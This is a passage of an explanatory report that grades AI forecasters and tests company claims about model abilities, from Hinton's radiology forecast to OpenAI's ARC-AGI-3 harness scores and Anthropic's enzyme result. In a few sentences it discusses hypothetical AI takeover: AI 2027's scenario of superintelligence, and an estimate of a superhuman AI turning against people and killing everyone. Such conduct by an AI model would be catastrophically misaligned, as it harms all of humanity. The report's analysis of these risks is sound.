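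His warning about jobs, made in a press interview in May 2025, is harder to score. US unemployment was then a little over 4%, so a rise to 10% would be obvious. But he said only that this could happen, and he gave a window of one to five years, so nobody can call the warning wrong before May 2030. A legislator could reasonably ask him what he expects to see by the end of 2027 if he is right.

Amodei has had some early successes as a forecaster. He bet on larger language models, and in August 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Many chatbot users would say this came true on time, although he proposed no formal test.

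### Altman and Suleyman

Altman made his best and most specific forecast in a March 2021 essay, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and few public forecasts about AI from that time have held up as well. He predicted that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, and chatbots were doing both by 2023. He also expected AI companions within ten years, and they arrived early too.

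Altman's statements about AGI are much vaguer. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date or definition, so nothing could show that he was wrong, and in August he called AGI "not a super useful term". He also wrote in the January post that companies may start using AI agents in 2025 and that these may "materially change the output of companies", which was easier to check. Companies did begin using agents that year, particularly for programming. There is much less evidence that agents materially changed companies' output, though this was a small miss because he had said only that it "may" happen.

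In 2026 Altman admitted that he had been wrong about AI's social and economic effects. This fits the rest of his record, since he has predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than their consequences. The admission also counts in his favour because it gives outsiders some sign that he learns from his mistakes.

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft's AI division. In 2023 he expected chatbots to stop making things up almost entirely by 2025. They improved, but at the end of 2025 lawyers were still getting into trouble for citing cases that chatbots had invented. In 2026 he forecast that AI would automate most tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. That depends partly on solving the same problem, because firms can hardly automate a task fully if somebody has to check every answer. His earlier mistake about when it would be solved is therefore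 a direct reason to doubt the new date.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, then added that it might take ten.

In 2025 American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record. The Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, about 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of reading images. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

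Hinton was partly right about reading images. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found at least as many cancers as pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. But most radiology AI programs look for one kind of problem in one kind of scan, while radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result. Hinton's forecast about the job depended on understanding radiology as well as neural networks, and he knew much less about radiology.

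His advice was worse than his forecast. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped training them in 2016 and AI had taken ten years or more to replace them, patients would have faced a shortage that nobody could fix quickly. Training a few too many would have done far less harm. Given his own estimate of five to ten years, the sensible policy was to keep training radiologists and watch the evidence.

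### Sceptics with dates of their own

Prominent sceptics have made confident mistakes too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a podcast interview that no system trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots could correctly answer what happens to the object.

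LeCun may still be right in his wider argument that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world, just as Hinton may yet be right about radiology. But LeCun offered the table as an example of something such models could never do, and that prediction failed much faster than Hinton's did. A reader who discounts Hinton's predictions about jobs because of his radiology forecast should also discount LeCun's predictions about the limits of language models.

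## What scoring many forecasters at once shows

Picking out a few forecasters can mislead as easily as picking out a few of one leader's predictions, because some people with no skill will have striking records by chance. If 100 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three will get all five right and about three will get all five wrong, but the average score will be close to two and a half. Scoring everyone who made a forecast guards against selective examples, but only if the collection is complete. People who make public predictions may also differ from colleagues who keep quiet.

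### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, after nearly four times as long. Two other predictions from the 1960s were also far too early. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected researchers to have substantially solved the problem of creating AI within a generation.

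Most of their colleagues seem to have been more cautious. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed several dozen computer scientists, about ten times the number known for public predictions before 1980. Their answers suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first large attempt to study such predictions together. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-like mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges and the year with a 50% chance for probabilities. If a person had dated only a partial or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

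The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. One popular explanation is that forecasters who name a date twenty years off can claim to be working on something important, with little risk of being proved wrong before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. The theory failed because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan fell within five years of the expected death.

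They found the same twenty-year pattern among 15 predictions that had already failed, and took this as a sign that newer predictions suffered from the same errors. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes nearly all predictions of a long wait. Predicting a twenty-year wait is also not a mistake in itself, since the last people to do so may turn out to be right.

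### What the corrections changed

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet, and both men agreed. The spreadsheet had no column for expertise, and they had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", roughly an expert's unexplained intuition. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups.

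Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again by occupation, with these results:

| Group | Expected human-level AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who were trying to build AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, but people who think a goal is close are also more likely to spend their careers on it. The collected forecasts don't show how much each of these factors explains the difference.

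Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also cleaned the collection. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how staff removed duplicates, surveys entered as one person's prediction, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. They then added a few missing predictions, bringing the total to 65. Six predictions from before 1980 all gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance one time in 64. Later predictions showed no such trend.

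AI Impacts then compared public predictions with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, although the comparison is rough and the difference ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. A gap like this would be expected if people with surprising views are keener to publish them, and it agrees with Michie's survey. Someone who averages the predictions in the news will probably get an earlier date than the profession itself expects.

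Many of the 65 dates are still in the future, so nobody can yet say how accurate the collection is. It is much better evidence that forecasters disagree than that they are wrong.

### Famous experts and single theories

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics and compared them with what happened, which nobody has done for AI. Between the mid-1980s and 2003 he questioned 284 people who commented or gave advice on political and economic trends for a living. They typically gave a probability for each of three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same. Tetlock gathered more than 80,000 probabilities and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

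He compared the experts with a rule that treated every outcome as equally likely and with simple formulas that extended recent trends. The experts did little better than the equal-chance rule and worse than the formulas. He also used a questionnaire on how they thought to separate "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality, perhaps because they knew enough to explain away awkward facts. The experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

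Fame may make people overconfident, or journalists may prefer confident people. Either way, the audience hears from worse forecasters than if it had picked experts at random. Some AI leaders resemble hedgehogs because they base most of their predictions on one idea, that more computing power brings more intelligence. But Tetlock did not study AI, and one big theory is sometimes right. Amodei's early bet on larger language models, for example, came from this idea.

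### The persuasion tournament

Tetlock later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2022 ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of some of the extinction estimates given earlier. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this, and the organisers paid prizes for good work.

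Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament was meant to combine specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce shared estimates, but in most categories the two groups did not reach them. The median specialist ended with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster with 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%, a roughly eightfold difference.

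The Forecasting Research Institute could later score 38 of the 172 questions, and it reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The figures below are the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
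| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score is about 0.58 for the specialists and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Four questions are a small sample, and these are related, so one unexpected advance in language models could upset all of the forecasts. But forecasters had also underestimated progress earlier, when Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that paid superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers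 also started too low but had improved by the second year, while the superforecasters were still too low. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated.

The specialists' better result on AI may reflect general optimism about technology more than knowledge. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, and the specialists were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median specialist had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the specialists had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

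Across the 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend.

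Accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to participants' views about existential risk, which is the most important result for judging warnings of extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Skill may still matter, because with only 38 questions, luck could hide a weak link. But these scores don't support claims that the best forecasters have shown the danger to be either small or large.

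### Forecasts for 2025

Another group of forecasters did much better on AI. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to make predictions for the year, and 421 took part. Most were fairly junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. These are roughly the views that sceptics call hype. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

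| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
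| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters came close on two of the five benchmarks, guessed too high on one and too low on two. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion rather than the outdated one. The forecasters also overestimated how much ordinary Americans would worry about technology.

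They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating for chemical, biological and nuclear danger from medium to high, which it did. This outcome is less independent than a test score because OpenAI decides its own ratings.

Less careful enthusiasts did worse. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, marks two of their predictions as false. The forecaster Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, by which he meant a program that could prove theorems as well as he could.

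### The Institute's expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts "fall far short" of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Even so, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

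The panel's near-term forecasts have been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, four years earlier than the panel had expected.

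A reader pointed out in the comments that the set contained only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two that no model had solved before, a smaller advance than it looks in percentages. The panel was still wrong about the score, but an error of three problems is weak evidence about how fast AI is improving in general.

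In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a different measure, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It tracks the longest software tasks an AI can complete at a chosen success rate, with length counted as the time a skilled person would need. At 80% success the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. With more than seven months of the year left, that result was already above the public's median forecast and less than half an hour below the other two.

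Panel members have slowly raised their estimates of AI's importance. They rate its likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who answered both times.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The panel shows how cautious forecasters have done, and *AI 2027* gives a similar test for dramatic ones. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published it in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began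 writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030, so it is unfair to present the story as what all its authors thought most likely.

*AI 2027* contained many checkable numbers, and in early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the story, graded those for 2025. For each measure, it compared the actual pace of change with the predicted pace, so a grade of 50% means change was half as fast as predicted. The average grade was about 65% (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

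Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower than in the story. The best score rose from 72% to 74.5% by the middle of 2025, about a fifth of the predicted rise to 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the story.

The authors graded themselves, which is a reason for some suspicion, but they published every prediction and chose a method that lowered their score. Averaging all 15 measures equally would have given 75%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown roughly as predicted, so they averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result.

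*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague, raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used a figure of about 75%. The grades are not directly comparable, because the authors had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and some predictions about computing power that had probably helped them. One of their lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research. An author explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they now thought they had overestimated the speed-up at the outset. They also admitted that the story was wrong about China, which has not merged its AI projects under state control as far as they know.

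Events have moved at 75% of the speed *AI 2027* predicted, so its timeline was too fast but far from absurd. At that rate, the authors calculate, by the middle of 2027 a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for code. However, the grades so far cover only the least dramatic predictions, such as revenue and computing power. Good grades on these do little to support the later predictions that people remember, a rapid leap to superintelligence and the possible end of humanity.

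Forecasts for the end of 2026 cannot be scored yet. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), in its annual scoring, graded ten of its own forecasts from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The forecasts had no probabilities, so the grades are little evidence of calibration, and the publisher advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

The scored evidence therefore shows errors in both directions. People who predicted dramatic change by a particular date, from Simon to Taelin, have usually been too early, and several dates announced for AGI have passed without it. Cautious panels, including some of the world's best general forecasters, have repeatedly expected too little from the next year or two of AI development, so a reader who corrected only for hype would have badly underestimated test scores.

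### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest results, published in September 2026, come from answers given in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

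The respondents gave the year by which they saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. Over eight years, the predicted wait fell from 45 years to 18. The respondents did not keep predicting a wait of twenty years, although their latest prediction is in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found popular.

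The answer depended heavily on how the question was worded. When AI Impacts asked instead about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that does every task better than people could presumably do every job. Anyone who quotes 2042 as AI researchers' opinion should also quote 2098.

Respondents also gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. So laboratory leaders who warn of such an outcome are not alone in their field. But the question covers more than extinction, and people who worry about such outcomes may have been more likely to reply. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less.

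The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a stricter test in 2026, defining AGI as a system on sale that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then. The median superforecaster said 2047, slightly earlier than the experts on this question.

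In 2025, Metaculus users moved their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) further into the future, and *AI 2027* also lengthened its forecasts. Some of this movement is automatic, because each month without AGI rules out the earliest dates and pushes the median back even if forecasters learn nothing else. A small delay is therefore poor evidence that progress has been slower than forecasters expected.

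### From test scores to the economy and extinction

Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and disagree completely about what will follow. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree more about how much the scores mean than about how fast they will rise. RE-Bench, for instance, gives an AI a few self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. An AI could therefore do better than human experts on the benchmark and still be unable to run a research project.

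METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small attempt to separate the two disagreements. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would happen to the pace of AI progress and to society in several hypothetical cases. People disagree about whether AI able to automate AI research would transform the economy, and better tests of research ability would not settle that disagreement.

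Economic effects can also be as large as test scores suggest, or larger. In 2025 the 421 forecasters predicted benchmark scores quite well but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Revenue shows that customers are willing to pay, but it doesn't establish that output or employment has changed across the economy.

The risk of extinction is even further removed from the questions on which forecasters have been scored. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass people this century, a 5% chance that such an AI would then turn against them, and a 15% chance that it would succeed in killing everyone if it did. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the tournament. If rapid progress convinces this person that AI is certain to surpass people, the estimate doubles to 0.75%, still only a quarter of the specialists'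 3%. The rest of the disagreement is about what a very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, which mathematics and programming tests don't measure.

More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. Others concern the share of people in work and software's share of the American economy, so the Institute will be able to compare forecasts of AI's abilities with forecasts of its effects.

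## Independent tests of what companies say their models can do

Before outsiders can test a capability claim, they have to establish exactly what the company claimed. Saying that a model "solved an open problem" could mean that it produced a new idea, combined old ones or found the answer in a forgotten paper. The model may also have succeeded once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

### Ten problems that were already solved

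Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has a website that lists the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and marks which are still open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

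Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). He marks a problem as open when he knows of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. Sellke's wording had been close to accurate, and finding papers that a specialist has overlooked is useful. But Weil presented a good literature search as ten discoveries, and checking with Bloom first would have prevented the mistake.

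AI produced original mathematics within seven months of the episode. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom himself came to see this and two other AI solutions as a "watershed moment". *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which he wrote with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, makes that judgment but adds that many of the other Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

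### Two out of 68

Even a correct solution is little evidence of how often a model succeeds. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao objected that companies announce their successes but not their failures, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also complained that companies often leave out the cost and the amount of human help, and that it is hard to tell how much of a solution had already been published.

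Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to meet most of these objections. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems, picking those he thought hardest and most interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It has one attempt per conjecture, with no human help or internet access, and must stop after 72 hours or $300 of computing. Nobody knew the answers in August 2026, so no model could have memorised them.

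Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, reports the results of testing five models on 68 problems. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, solved two, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. On 3 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of problems with known answers. Both results are probably right, but a reader who saw only the 98% would badly overestimate the chance that Astra could solve an important open problem.

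At $300 an attempt and a success rate of 3%, each solution costs about $10,000, which is modest for a result worth a paper in a leading journal. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, bringing the total to five solved conjectures and the cost to over $220,000. One of the five, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He asked whether the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it need not be, however small the fraction. But Epoch also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures without success.

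The test probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument and then fail to translate it into Lean. The original disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long. A later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because the disproof relied on a result that nobody had yet translated. The test also cannot measure how original a proof is, since a famous problem may turn out to need only a small change to a known method.

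### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the Navier–Stokes claim

The 3% soon looked low for another reason. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. By 29 October, within three months of the list's creation, a quarter of its conjectures (17 of 68) had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release.

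The quarter and the 3% measure different things. Epoch gave each model one attempt at a fixed price. OpenAI used a different model, and outsiders do not know how many problems it tried or how much it spent. If it attempted all 652 open problems many times, its success rate per attempt could be very low. That rate should matter to a research director deciding whether to pay for the model, though it won't matter to a mathematician who wants the answer to one of the 17.

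If a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, anyone with the software can check that the proof is valid without trusting OpenAI. People still have to check whether the Lean statement matches the English claim and whether the result is new. Epoch lists the solutions and links to OpenAI's proofs, but has not reported checking them itself. OpenAI warned that manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, and specialists may need months or years to read hundreds of them.

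In September, OpenAI made its most ambitious claim, that it had used the same unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, normally waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians, so it is unlikely to confirm the result before late 2028.

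Credit for the solution is also in dispute. A leading mathematician said he had been using OpenAI's models to work towards a solution for some time, and elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports suspicions that the company built on the ideas of two Spanish mathematicians. A valid proof would show that the problem is solved, but not how much of the solution came from the AI.

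### One model with two scores

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It claimed in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The non-profit ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores more for using fewer moves.

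ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra and reported two very different results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The results depended on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that the company designed.

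| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness at the time deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew past 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI pointed out that its own products use these settings.

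This is a reasonable argument for using the higher score to measure what customers get. The lower score is better for comparing companies, since every model plays under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

OpenAI's launch table was misleading because it compared scores from different harnesses. It put Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the comparison spread widely and admits that the outlet had repeated it without the caveat. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, eight times its predecessor's score, so OpenAI had a very impressive result even when both models used the same harness.

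ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve all of the games. But OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a typical person would fall well short of 100%. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them.

Some launch claims went beyond what these tests showed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that "it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The "most intelligent" claim is doubtful even on OpenAI's own figures. The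 company's launch table gives Astra 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

Anthropic announced on 23 September that its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". Amodei called the result a "molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards, as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports.

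The scientists had asked about 950 copies of Claude to search genetic databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours the agents picked out about 3,500 candidates, which they narrowed to 20. One agent noticed an unusual pattern of repeated DNA beside a reverse transcriptase gene found in viruses that infect bacteria. In the company's report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They named the enzymes ARTs.

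Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory checks. They reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and put the repeated DNA into *E. coli*. In both cases the repeats produced small RNA molecules. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that the scientists had not shown that the enzyme works, that it uses those RNA molecules, or that the system can edit genes. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's press release. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary. Amodei used the word "suspect", but it was bold to suspect gene editing when nobody at the company had yet observed any activity from the enzyme.

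Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Mestre came across them in 2022 and is named as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group had not published the work, but Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and Mestre had been discussing the enzymes for years and that many people in the field knew about them.

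Mestre had also given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. He suspects that this material may have reached later models through training, or that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the enzymes and steered the AI towards them. He told elDiarioAR that he had no proof his work had been used and thought the training explanation was the less likely one. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that its biologists could not see them.

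Both accounts could be honest. A few specialists could know of enzymes that are not in the published literature, and an AI searching the same databases could find them independently. Mestre finds this hard to believe because the enzymes are rare and the repeats are difficult to tell from random DNA, but he acknowledged that coincidences happen and that everyone in the field does much the same things. An outsider would need the exact prompts, the complete transcripts and a search of the training data to decide how much Claude did alone. Anthropic did not describe the prompts precisely in its report, and only the company can search the training data.

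### Warnings about dangerous models

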